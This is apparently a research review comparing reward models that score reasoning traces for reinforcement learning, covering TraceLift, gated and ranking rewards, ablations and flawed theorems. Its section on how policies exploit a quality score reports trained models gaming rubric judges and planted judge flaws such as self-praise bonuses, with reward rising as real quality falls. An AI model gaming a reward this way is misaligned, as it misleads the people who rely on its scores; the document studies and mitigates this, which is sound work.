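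The comparison leaves out some alternatives that need no reward model. One is majority voting, which takes the most common of the 16 answers and often improves accuracy a good deal. Another is choosing the shortest trace, which would show whether the reward model mainly rewards brevity. Part of the gain could also come from preferring finished traces to truncated ones. Zhang and colleagues capped their training traces at 8,192 tokens but give no limit for the AIME solutions. If a similar cap applied, some traces would have stopped before reaching an answer.

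### Whether injected errors prepare a scorer for natural ones

In TraceLift, Han and colleagues don't measure how well their scorer ranks traces containing a model's own mistakes, although it has to do this during reinforcement learning. The closest evidence is Chi and Wang's work on logic, where process reward models trained on injected errors got better at choosing among naturally written solutions.

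Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result in *VersaPRM*, where they trained a process reward model on many subjects at once. They had a language model rewrite steps of correct solutions to contain specific types of error, much as TraceLift does. Adding these steps to the training data brought no significant improvement.

But they already had 47,163 solutions with natural errors. Their result suggests that injected errors add little when natural ones are plentiful. It doesn't show how well a scorer trained only on injected errors would do. TraceLift could test this by training one scorer on each kind of error and comparing them on natural traces for new problems.

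### From mathematics to law and philosophy

Zeng and colleagues also tested how well existing process reward models for mathematics work in other subjects. They used up to 150 questions per subject from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the solutions.

They used the scores for weighted majority voting, which adds up the scores of the solutions that give the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If three solutions answer A with scores of 0.4 each and two answer B with scores of 0.9 each, B wins by 1.8 to 1.2. The table shows accuracy with plain voting among 16 solutions and the change, in percentage points, from weighting the votes.

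| Subject | Plain voting | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Psychology | 61.60% | −0.13 | +0.67 |
| Law | 35.93% | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| Biology | 75.38% | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.67 | +0.20 |
| All except mathematics | 56.61% | +0.40 | +0.71 |

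Both models helped in subjects that involve a lot of calculation and made almost no difference in others. Math-Shepherd's gain in law was equivalent to only about two questions out of 145.

Weighted voting also makes a scorer look better than it is in subjects where it can't judge quality. If it gives every solution the same score, the result is plain voting, and accuracy doesn't fall. A change near zero in philosophy is therefore compatible with scores that are unrelated to quality there. Best-of-N selection would be a stricter test, because one badly overrated solution is enough to produce a wrong answer.

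The small gains could also mean that there was nothing to find, if a subject's candidate solutions rarely contained the right answer. Zeng and colleagues' own reward model rules this out for law. They took a process reward model for mathematics and trained it further on solutions from all 14 subjects. In law, it beat plain voting by 7.9 points, compared with 1.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. (The 1.3 is higher than the figure in the table, presumably because this comparison used more solutions per question.)

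The training data included other law questions from MMLU-Pro, so the gain of 7.9 points shows that training on a subject helps in that subject, not that the scorer transfers to a new one.

Such data is hard to collect. Zeng and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model the right answer and definitions of good and bad steps, then had it find the first wrong step in each solution. They checked 90 solutions by hand and agreed with 83% of the model's verdicts that a solution was sound and 70% of its verdicts that a solution contained an error. When they gave the model neither the definitions nor the answer, the first figure fell to 7% and the second to 62%.

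They removed the two together, so we can't attribute the drop to the missing answer alone. Still, the drop is a bad sign for subjects where questions have no agreed answer, which is where a scorer of reasoning would be most useful.

### Four scorers trained on fourteen subjects

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same MMLU-Pro data to compare four types of reward model. All four read the whole solution, but they differ in what their training labels describe and in whether they write a critique before giving a verdict.

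| Training labels | Gives a score directly | Writes a critique first |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | Outcome scorer | Outcome critic |
| Is each step right? | Step scorer | Step critic |

A critic's score is the probability it gives to "Yes" at the end of its critique, averaged over ten critiques for MMLU-Pro. In mathematics, where people had labelled the steps, the results matched earlier research. The step scorer beat the outcome scorer at best-of-N selection, and the critics beat both.

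Across the 14 subjects, however, the outcome scorer did about as well as the step scorer, the step critic fell behind, and the outcome critic was best overall. The ranking was the same with two other underlying models. So a choice of reward model based on mathematics problems didn't carry over to other subjects.

Lee and colleagues also had each reward model classify single solutions as right or wrong, with a score cutoff of 0.5. The outcome scorer did better than the step scorer on this test, although the two had been about equal at picking the best of several solutions to the same problem. The step scorer's scores were therefore less reliable across problems, a weakness that best-of-N tests alone would not have shown. One possible reason is that it takes the lowest step score as the score of the whole solution, which lowers the scores of long solutions.

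Lee and colleagues then applied the trained models, unchanged, to three other sets of questions:

- On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the outcome critic was again the best of the four.
- On the medical exam questions of MedQA and the law exam questions of LEXam, both critics clearly beat both scorers. The outcome critic beat the step critic on solutions by SmolLM3-3B and roughly matched it on solutions by gemma-2-9b-it.

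The medical and legal results come from only those two small models. Lee and colleagues left out the other three models that had written solutions for MMLU-Pro because those models did so badly on these exams, even compared with random guessing. The exam subjects are also less new than they seem, since MMLU-Pro already includes law and health.

### What training on other subjects adds

To measure the value of mixed training, Lee and colleagues trained a separate reward model of each type on each subject and compared its accuracy on that subject with that of the model trained on all 14. The outcome and step scorers were much less accurate when trained on only one subject, with a slightly larger drop for the outcome scorer. The critics lost little accuracy and in some cases improved.

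The mixed training set was also many times larger, so this result could mean either that lessons about reasoning carry over from one subject to another or that the scorers needed more examples. A fair test would compare one subject with a mixture of the same size.

Lee and colleagues attribute the critics' advantage to better use of what the language model has already learned. A model that can explain why a contract argument fails doesn't need thousands of examples to learn to reject it, while a scorer has to learn from its labels how to turn the model's internal numbers into a verdict. But critics are slower. In their setup, the outcome critic took 0.0571 seconds per solution, more than a hundred times as long as the outcome scorer, which took 0.0005 seconds.

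TraceLift's reward model most resembles the outcome scorer. It reads the whole trace, outputs numbers without a critique, and learns from about 3,000 problems in one subject. If the pattern holds, narrow training should hurt this kind of model most. The analogy is loose, though, because TraceLift's rubric labels carry more information per trace than a single right-or-wrong label, which may reduce the number of examples it needs.

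### When a wrong step still counts as a success

Success in all these tests depends on the final answer, which matters most for traces that contain a mistake but end correctly. Such traces make up 15.3% of ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions in which people have marked the wrong steps. Lee and colleagues call them "aha" traces, after the moment when a model detects an error and recovers. The step-based models did particularly badly on these traces because they rejected them despite their correct final answers.

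Some of those rejections are correct for a reward model that is supposed to judge reasoning. The definition of an "aha" trace covers any solution with a wrong step and a right answer, whether the mistake was corrected or the answer was reached by luck. A trace that cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 would count, and a reward model that rejected it would lose marks. To find out which behaviour is better, someone would have to separate the corrected solutions from the lucky ones.

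Lee and colleagues tested whether the outcome models were just memorising answers by replacing the intermediate steps of these solutions with steps from other solutions and keeping the ending. Accuracy fell sharply, more so for the 7-billion-parameter models than for the 1.5-billion ones. The outcome models therefore use the reasoning, but only to predict the answer.

Long traces are a general problem for step-based models because each step is another chance for error. Suppose a step scorer wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, independently of one another, and one rejection is enough to fail a trace. A sound five-step trace then passes about 90% of the time, and a sound 40-step trace about 45% of the time. Lee and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how the errors vary and correlate, that the expected squared error in the logarithm of a step-based score grows at least in proportion to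 the number of steps, while an outcome model's error stays within a fixed bound.

Their data support this unevenly. Across subjects, the correlation between the average number of steps and the improvement over majority voting was −0.608 for the step critic but practically zero (−0.058) for the step scorer. It was 0.316 for the outcome scorer and 0.399 for the outcome critic.

Another problem, specific to the step critic, was that it learned mostly from short solutions and then had to judge longer ones. To build its training data, Lee and colleagues kept a critique only if its verdicts matched the label of every step up to the first error, and long solutions rarely passed this filter. The critic improved least in the subjects where the filter had changed solution lengths most, with a correlation of −0.625. But when they improved the labels and relaxed the filter, more solutions passed and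 the critic got no better, so it isn't clear that the filter was the cause.

TraceLift and the Thinking Reward Model give each whole trace a single score, which avoids the build-up of step errors. Such a score may still be unreliable on traces much longer than those in training. TraceLift's mathematics traces, for example, mostly run to about 50 words, far shorter than the working a reasoning model produces for a competition problem.

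### Training on code alone

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model only on programs. They ran reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B-Base with about 24,000 programming problems and kept the programs it wrote during training, which ranged from poor to good as the model improved. They then trained the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs in which the better program passed every test and the worse program failed at least one. They also used programs written for a different problem as bad examples, so that the reward model would learn to check whether the code fits the task.

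On RM-Bench, the finished reward model beat earlier ones by 3.3 points on code. It also beat them by an average of 2.7 points in the general and reasoning categories, although it was trained only on code. At the least, a reward model can learn to judge code without losing its ability to judge other subjects.

A reward model's score on chat or mathematics depends partly on the model its developers started from, so the cleanest test of whether code training improved its judgement is the change from that model's score. RM-Bench tests only whether a reward model ranks two responses in the right order, so it can't show whether score levels carry over from code to mathematics.

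Transfer from general training to code was less successful. Zhu and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model, to choose the best of eight programs on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Its choices scored 37.7, compared with 43.6 for CURE, which selects programs by running them on unit tests. Zhu and colleagues' own reward model performed about as well as unit-test methods, but with a tenth of the delay.

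A reward model trained on general preference data will probably have trouble spotting bugs that only show up when a program runs. It may also have trouble judging the plans in TraceLift's programming traces, where one missing edge case can make the program fail.

### TraceLift's separate scorers for code and mathematics

According to ScottHan's *Released TraceLift Reason RMs*, the page that accompanies the released files, there are two checkpoints, one for code and one for mathematics. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used the same training method. Han and colleagues, however, describe "a Reasoning RM" in the singular, and its input format includes a tag that marks each task as code or mathematics, which would fit a single model for both.

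Neither the paper nor the release page reports what happens when the code scorer grades mathematics traces, or the reverse. The high held-out accuracy therefore applies to one subject and a scorer trained for it.

The mathematics and code scorers can't be fully swapped because only step coherence has the same wording in both rubrics. If the mathematics scorer were given a plan for sorting a list, its calculation head would still return a class, but that class would have no clear meaning. The code scorer has a non-leakage head, trained to give lower scores to traces that reveal the finished program. On a mathematics trace that properly works through to the answer, that head might lower the score for good work, or the answer might not affect the score because it isn't code.

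Despite all this, a scorer could still rank traces correctly in the other subject. Coherence and a grasp of the problem matter in both subjects, and a trace that is much worse than another will often be worse on these too. The absolute scores are less likely to carry over, because each scorer learned its scale from one judge prompt and one mix of flaws. Nothing in its training makes a 0.7 for a program plan equivalent to a 0.7 for a word problem.

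Both checkpoints are public, so anyone with the held-out groups could easily test this by having the mathematics scorer grade the programming groups and the code scorer grade the mathematics groups. Pair accuracy would measure how well each scorer orders the answers within a group, and the average error in the total score would measure how far its scores are from the judge's. A third check is whether the step coherence head still follows the judge's coherence grades more closely than its grades on the other dimensions, which would suggest that the head still measures coherence.

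Results from trained policies don't show whether the scorer works on new problems and subjects. Han and colleagues evaluate their mathematics policies on problems harder than those in GSM8K, and Zhang and colleagues evaluate theirs on science questions, but neither evaluation uses the reward model. A policy can learn a habit on familiar problems, such as keeping track of units, and use it on unfamiliar ones that the reward model would score inaccurately.

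The alternative to reusing a scorer across subjects is to build a new rubric for each subject, as Weir and colleagues do with their lists of typical errors. The rubric's dimensions then fit the subject, but building each list requires correct solutions, and a trained scorer would also need a new set of graded traces.

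## Using the score to train a reasoning model

During reinforcement learning, the policy keeps changing in response to the score, so a reward model that does well on a fixed set of traces can still be a poor training signal. Developers usually combine the quality score with a verifier's result. How they combine the two determines whether a trace that fails the verifier can still earn a reward because it reads well.

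### Uplift, a gate and a ranking

In TraceLift, the policy writes only the reasoning, and the frozen executor turns it into a program or answer for the verifier to check. To find out whether the trace helped, Han and colleagues have the executor attempt the problem $K$ times with the trace and $K$ times without it. The executor uplift $u$ is the difference between the two success rates, and the reward is

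$$R = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,q\,u, \qquad u = \hat p - \hat p_0$$

where $V$ is the verifier's 1 or 0, $q$ is the quality score, $\hat p$ is the success rate with the trace and $\hat p_0$ is the rate without it. The main experiments use $K = 3$. A trace earns the full bonus only if it reads well and also turns failure into success.

Zhang and colleagues use a gate. Their policy writes its own answers, so there is no executor, and the reward is

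$$r = V\,(1 - \alpha + \alpha q)$$

Here $q$ is the Thinking Reward Model's score after a sigmoid maps it to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Correct traces receive a reward between 0.8 and 1, depending on $q$, and wrong ones receive 0.

*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) uses a ranking instead of a score. An LLM judge reads all the correct traces in a rollout group together and sorts them into tiers, with ties allowed. Each correct trace gets one point for every other correct trace it ranks above and half a point for every one it ties with, and the total is divided by the number of other correct traces. The method then subtracts the group's average to centre these scores on zero and adds the result to the verifier's reward of 1. Wrong traces keep a reward of zero.

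An invented rollout group can be used to compare the three rewards. Suppose the executor solves a problem in one of three attempts without help, in all three with trace A or B, and in none with trace C or D. For the gate and the ranking, the policy's own answers are right in traces A and B and wrong in C and D.

| Trace | Quality | Uplift | TraceLift reward | Gated reward | Ranking reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
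| A: clear and correct | 0.9 | +0.67 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.50 |
| B: muddled but correct | 0.4 | +0.67 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| C: fluent but wrong | 0.8 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| D: muddled and wrong | 0.2 | −0.33 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO converts these rewards into the following advantages:

| Trace | Verifier alone | TraceLift | Gate | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.00 | +1.19 | +1.10 | +1.63 |
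| B | +1.00 | +0.78 | +0.89 | 0 |
| C | −1.00 | −1.11 | −1.00 | −0.82 |
| D | −1.00 | −0.86 | −1.00 | −0.82 |

All three favour A over B, but by very different amounts. The ranking favours A most strongly and gives B no positive advantage, even though B is correct. If three of the four traces were correct and the judge ranked them without ties, the lowest-ranked correct trace would get an advantage of −0.45, and the policy would become less likely to write it. The gate can also make a correct trace less likely, but with $\alpha$ at 0.2 this happens only when nearly every trace in the group is correct.

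### What the group average removes

Because GRPO cancels any constant that a group's rewards share, the order of the traces and the relative size of the gaps between them matter most. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes any common multiplier. Suppose every trace in a group is correct. The gated reward is then $1-\alpha+\alpha q_i$, and

$$A_i = \frac{\alpha(q_i - \bar q)}{\alpha\,\sigma_q} = \frac{q_i - \bar q}{\sigma_q}$$

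where $\bar q$ and $\sigma_q$ are the mean and standard deviation of the quality scores. The weight $\alpha$ has cancelled. A weight of 0.2 looks cautious, but in an all-correct group the quality score drives the update at full strength, and a weight of 0.01 would have almost exactly the same effect. These are the groups that give no signal under a verifier alone, so they are where a quality score is most useful and also where nothing else restrains it.

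The choice of $\alpha$ does matter in mixed groups. When $\alpha$ is 0.8, trace B's advantage in the example falls from 0.89 to 0.41, because a correct but muddled trace now receives little more than half the full reward.

All traces for a problem share TraceLift's baseline, but it doesn't cancel, because the bonus expands to $q\hat p - q\hat p_0$ and the second term changes with each trace's quality. If the executor always solves the problem without help, the uplift can't be positive. Four correct traces that leave its success rate at 100% then all earn 0.5, and the policy learns nothing from the differences in their quality. TraceLift therefore provides a signal in all-correct groups only if the executor sometimes fails without help.

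### A penalty for writing well

When uplift is negative, multiplying it by quality penalizes higher-quality traces more. Traces C and D in the example do equal harm, but C loses more reward because its quality score is higher. GRPO then pushes the policy away from C harder than from D.

The effect is clearer when every trace in a group lowers the executor's success rate. Suppose four traces all lower it from a third to zero, and their quality scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Their rewards are −0.13, −0.10, −0.07 and −0.03, and their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Training therefore makes the policy more likely to write the trace with the lowest quality score.

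A policy whose plan fails should still learn to reason coherently. A persuasive wrong plan may be more dangerous than an obviously confused one, but the uplift already measures how much the plan lowered the executor's performance. Multiplying by quality only when the uplift is positive would remove the problem, though Han and colleagues don't report trying this.

Noise also makes the sign of the uplift unreliable. If the executor succeeds half the time with or without the trace, three attempts with it and three without will give different success rates 69% of the time. Half of those differences will be negative, and quality will then count against the trace. These errors average out over many groups, but they make each update noisier.

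### Does the gate leave the best policies unchanged?

Zhang and colleagues state a theorem that a policy is optimal under the gated reward if and only if it is optimal under the verifier's reward alone.

The theorem is false as stated, and two policies are enough to show it. Both always answer correctly, but one writes traces with a quality of 0.9 and the other writes traces with a quality of 0.4. Under the verifier alone, both receive a reward of 1 every time, so both are optimal. Under the gated reward, they receive 0.98 and 0.88, so the second policy is no longer optimal.

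The proof relies on a standard result about potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus at each step equal to the change in some function $\Phi$ of the text so far. Ignoring discounting, the bonuses over a whole trace add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the problem and $s_T$ is the finished trace. Shaping leaves the optimal policies alone when this total doesn't depend on what the policy writes, which normally means setting $\Phi(s_T)$ to zero. Zhang and colleagues set it to the quality score of the finished trace. The total is then the quality bonus itself, which obviously depends on the trace. Setting it to zero would rescue the theorem but remove the bonus.

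When $\alpha$ is 0.2, every correct trace earns at least 0.8 and every wrong one earns 0, so a policy that could choose freely among all possible traces for each problem would always choose a correct one to maximize its reward. But a real network may have to trade accuracy against style. A policy that is right 90% of the time with a quality of 0.9 earns 0.882 on average, slightly more than the 0.88 for a policy that is always right with a quality of 0.4. The gate therefore doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy, but a policy can't increase its reward by giving up more than a fifth of its accuracy.

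A companion theorem gives a minimum improvement per update, which grows with the variance of the quality scores. It can't be right either, because a policy that already answers everything correctly has no accuracy left to gain, yet the formula still gives a positive minimum whenever the policy's traces vary in quality. The mistake seems to be a sign that gets flipped between two lines of the proof. The errors in the theorems don't affect the experiments, but the experiments are now the only support for the gate.

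### TraceLift's results

Han and colleagues trained three small models for 600 steps each and compared TraceLift with training on the verifier's result alone. In testing, the trained policy writes a trace and a frozen executor from the same model family completes the task. No quality scores or uplift are computed at this stage. The table shows the percentage of problems solved across four code and four mathematics benchmarks.

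| Model | Task | Untrained | Verifier reward only | TraceLift | Gain over verifier only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 50.49 | 52.28 | 54.89 | 2.61 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Code | 25.81 | 32.49 | 34.45 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | 64.74 | 65.88 | 68.32 | 2.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 46.51 | 64.72 | 69.23 | 4.51 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Mathematics | 12.74 | 22.13 | 23.82 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 71.20 | 71.50 | 72.34 | 0.84 |

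TraceLift had the best score on all eight benchmarks for all three models. That consistency is the strongest evidence for it, because most of the gains are small. The 2.61-point gain on code is 32 more problems solved out of 1,228, a total that counts HumanEval's 164 problems twice, once with the original tests and once with stricter ones.

Much of TraceLift's 4.51-point lead in mathematics comes from SVAMP, a benchmark of simple word problems. It accounts for 300 of the 3,438 test problems but 63 of the 155 extra correct answers. The verifier-only policy scored unusually low there, at 68.67%. Those runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. When Han and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the verifier-only policy reached 83.67% on SVAMP, and TraceLift's overall lead in mathematics shrank to 1.78 points. Its lead on code stayed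 about the same, at 2.36 points.

It is hard to tell how much these results would vary between training runs. Han and colleagues describe every figure as an average over three runs with different seeds. But all 36 benchmark scores for code correspond to whole numbers of solved problems, and averages of three different results would usually include fractions. The most likely explanation is that they tested each trained policy three times. The tests always use the model's most probable next token, so repeating them would give the same score and would not measure variation between training runs.

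Near the end of training on code, TraceLift's traces averaged 136 tokens, compared with 166 for the verifier-only policy and 128 for the untrained model, so the gains don't come from longer traces. Average uplift rose from 0.03 in the first 100 steps to about 0.07 in the last 100, so even after training, the traces helped this executor only a little.

One of Han and colleagues' examples shows what a useful trace can look like. The task is to count the vowels in a word, where "y" counts only as the last letter. The untrained policy tends to leave out the rule for "y". The verifier-only policy mentions the rule but can also put "y" in the general list of vowels, so the executor may count it twice. TraceLift's policy keeps the rule for "y" separate from the general list.

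Although TraceLift trained the mathematics policies for a particular executor, they also did better than the verifier-only policies when they wrote both the reasoning and the answer themselves. Their averages were higher by 4.57, 0.67 and 0.32 points for the three models, in the order of the table.

### What the ablations can separate

To see which parts of the reward matter, Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on code with several altered versions.

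| Reward | Code average |
|---|---|
| TraceLift: $0.5V + 0.5qu$ | 54.89 |
| Quality times uplift, without the verifier: $qu$ | 52.69 |
| Verifier only: $V$ | 52.28 |
| Quality without uplift: $0.5V + 0.5q$ | 51.55 |
| Prompted judge in place of the reward model | 51.55 |

Adding the quality score without uplift gave a worse result than leaving it out. The difference is only nine problems, so it may be chance, but the gap to full TraceLift is 41 problems.

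Han and colleagues conclude that a quality score is useful only with measured uplift. The ablation doesn't quite show this, because removing uplift also allows wrong traces to earn the quality bonus. In the earlier example, the fluent but wrong trace C would get a reward of 0.40, and its advantage would rise from −1.00 under the verifier alone to −0.43. If every trace in a group failed, training would favor the one that sounded best. A gate that gives the bonus only to correct traces prevents this without any executor runs. An experiment with the reward $0.5V + 0.5Vq$ is missing, and it would show whether uplift adds anything beyond making quality conditional on success.

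For the last row of the table, Han and colleagues replaced the trained reward model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted with the same rubric. It gave a perfect score to 573 of 600 logged traces (95.5%), and its average score was 0.99. Such a judge can hardly distinguish between traces in a group. The paper doesn't break the scores down by training step, so we can't tell whether they were this high from the start or rose as the policy learned to produce traces that the judge scores highly. The judge's size may also matter, since it was no larger than the policy.

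The run with the saturated judge is an accidental control. With $q$ stuck at 1, the reward becomes $0.5V + 0.5(\hat p - \hat p_0)$. The baseline now cancels within the group, which leaves the average of one executor result and the success rate over three more. In expectation, this is the verifier-only reward with less noise, so it should have worked at least as well. The model trained with it solved nine fewer problems, which suggests that differences of this size are noise. The run is also the basis for the paper's best evidence that the trained quality score helped, since full TraceLift solved 41 more problems with a reward that differs in little else.

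The results with different numbers of executor runs also point to noise. The code average was 53.75 with one run per estimate, 54.89 with three and 53.18 with five. Han and colleagues suggest that averaging over five runs blurs small but useful differences between traces. But more executor runs give a more accurate estimate of the same quantity, and a simpler explanation is that results vary by a point or two from one training run to the next. If so, single training runs can't establish most of the differences in the table.

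### Gains from the gated reward

Zhang and colleagues trained three models for 300 steps on the same collection of science and mathematics problems they had used to build their preference data. They compared the verifier alone with two gated rewards, one using ReasonFlux-PRM-7B and one using their Thinking Reward Model. The table gives separate averages for five science and general reasoning benchmarks and for five mathematics benchmarks.

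| Model | Science: verifier | Science: ReasonFlux | Science: Thinking Reward Model | Maths: verifier | Maths: ReasonFlux | Maths: Thinking Reward Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.3 | 17.5 | 19.4 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.9 | 30.1 | 31.1 | 44.0 | 44.5 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9 | 29.8 | 31.8 | 20.4 | 23.2 | 24.2 |

Adding the Thinking Reward Model to the verifier raised results by 2.0 to 3.9 points. The process reward model also helped in every case, so part of the benefit seems to come from having any reasonable quality score behind the gate. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on four GPUs took slightly longer, 49 hours instead of 44.

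Some of the largest gains were on small tests. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, Llama's score rose from 29.3% to 36.4%, a gain of about 14 questions. Gains on SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate subjects, ranged from 0.3 to 1.8 points.

Raising $\alpha$ mostly erased the benefit. For the 7-billion-parameter model, increasing the weight from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered the science average from 30.0 to 28.1 and the mathematics average from 45.7 to 43.8, almost the same as with the verifier alone. Since $\alpha$ cancels in all-correct groups, the drop probably came from mixed groups, where a high weight reduces the reward for correct traces that score badly.

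Zhang and colleagues also found that the trained policies reasoned better, according to pairwise comparisons on the four ME² dimensions. DeepSeek-V3.2 made those comparisons and had also labelled the reward model's training data, so the result confirms that the policies learned this judge's preferences but can't show whether those preferences are right.

### Ranking correct traces against each other

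Jia and colleagues looked for cases in which a model answers a question about an image and its reasoning supports one answer but it gives another. In one example, the reasoning arrives at −11 but the final answer is 10, which happens to be correct. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with four rewards and measured ordinary accuracy and reliable accuracy, which leaves out correct answers that an LLM judge finds inconsistent with the reasoning.

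| Reward | Accuracy | Reliable accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.0 | 47.3 |
| Verifier only | 53.6 | 47.4 |
| Verifier plus process reward model | 49.1 | 46.8 |
| Verifier plus separate judge scores | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| Verifier plus ranking | 55.9 | 54.7 |

Training on the verifier alone raised accuracy by 4.6 points but barely raised reliable accuracy, which reached about 51% after 20 to 30 steps and then declined. The share of all responses with inconsistent reasoning rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. The ranking reward prevented the decline in reliable accuracy and also gave the highest accuracy.

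Only the ranking restricts its bonus to correct answers. The process reward model and the separate judge scores can add as much as one point to any trace, so a wrong answer with perfect-looking steps can earn as much as a correct answer whose steps the scorer rejects. This could explain why adding the process reward model lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Jia and colleagues attribute the ranking's advantage to comparing traces side by side, but some of its lead over separate scores may come from restricting the bonus. A fair comparison would apply the same restriction to all three methods.

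They also judged the same traces four times and found that the ranking rewards varied 37.6% less than the separate scores. Again, the ranking always gives wrong traces exactly zero, which lowers the average variation however steady the judge is. The exact formula for turning ranks into rewards made little difference, with four versions giving reliable accuracies between 53.2% and 54.7%.

*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite gate. A response earns the full reward if it meets every factual criterion in its rubric, including those on intermediate results. Criteria about the reasoning process count only if the response misses a factual criterion. The aim is to avoid penalizing a correct solution that takes an unexpected route. This reward would give a training signal when all four traces fail, but it would treat traces A and B as equal. It addresses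 a shortage of feedback on hard problems but does not improve reasoning that already reaches the right answer.

### How policies exploit a quality score

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists several forms of reward hacking seen in reasoning models, including very short steps, meaningless repetition and reasoning that never solves the problem. The most detailed evidence on rubric rewards comes from written answers to medical and scientific questions, so it applies to reasoning traces only by analogy.

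Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rubric scores from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular checkpoints, three leading models graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The researchers then calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three models rejected.

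With the weak judge, the share of rejected credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Part of the rise may have come from real improvements running out, which left a larger share of errors among the new credits. But the policy also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 28%, and the HealthBench score kept rising.

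The weak judge wrongly gave credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements, implied a claim without stating it, or merely addressed the right general topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often.

A stronger judge couldn't make up for a bad rubric, though. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three outside models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid, so adding material nearly always raised the score.

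TraceLift's mathematics rubric is less vulnerable to this, since arithmetic errors and unsupported steps lower the score. But a policy could still raise its score by writing more if the reward model gives longer reasoning higher scores.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws in a judge to see when a policy would exploit them. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a fixed format or self-praise, and tracked the ordinary score separately. The policy exploited the flaw in six of eight settings. The total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell.

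Exploitation started between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature correlated with good responses early in training. In the experiment with a self-praise bonus, self-praise was more common in bad answers. The policy would presumably have discovered the bonus faster if it had praised itself equally often in good and bad answers. The pattern is based on six runs, but it matters for learned scorers because their shortcuts are features that correlated with quality in the training data.

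Training with an unaltered judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Given these timings, the published runs with reasoning rewards look rather short. Zhang and colleagues stopped at 300 steps, with both the quality score and test accuracy above their verifier-only levels. This is good evidence that no serious exploitation had begun by then, but little evidence about what would happen by step 1,000. Han and colleagues trained for 600 steps but report no independent check on the quality of the final traces.

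A crude reward doesn't always lead to obvious cheating. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that received a bonus for writing at least three lines of reasoning, regardless of their content. On 1,319 grade-school problems, it averaged about six lines. Correct responses had more lines than incorrect ones (6.5 against 5.5), and a larger share of those lines contained arithmetic. Padding would probably have produced the opposite pattern. But lines beyond the third did not increase the bonus, so the reward did little to encourage padding.

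### Limiting exploitation

Giving the quality bonus only for correct answers prevents the worst outcome, in which a policy sacrifices correctness for reasoning that looks good. *ReCode* (2025) uses such a gate in programming, adding the reasoning score only when a program passes every test. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a policy trained without a gate, which earned separate rewards for correct answers and desirable behaviours. By step 1302, its total reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. The account recommends a gate on the grounds that reweighting the rewards would only move the problem.

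A gate has no effect on exploitation among correct traces, where the policy can still learn to produce whatever the scorer overrates. When every trace in a group is correct, GRPO applies the scorer's preference at full strength. Limiting this exploitation requires a better or less predictable scorer.

Larger judges and better instructions both help. According to *CLARity* (2025), very small models miss inconsistencies in reasoning, while models with around 7 billion parameters can spot them but may lack the subject knowledge to tell real reasoning from a plausible shortcut. Weir and colleagues gave a judge their list of typical errors and used its verdicts as the reward for Qwen3-4B. The trained model was nearly as accurate as one trained with a verifier, and its training used less than a fifth as many known answers.

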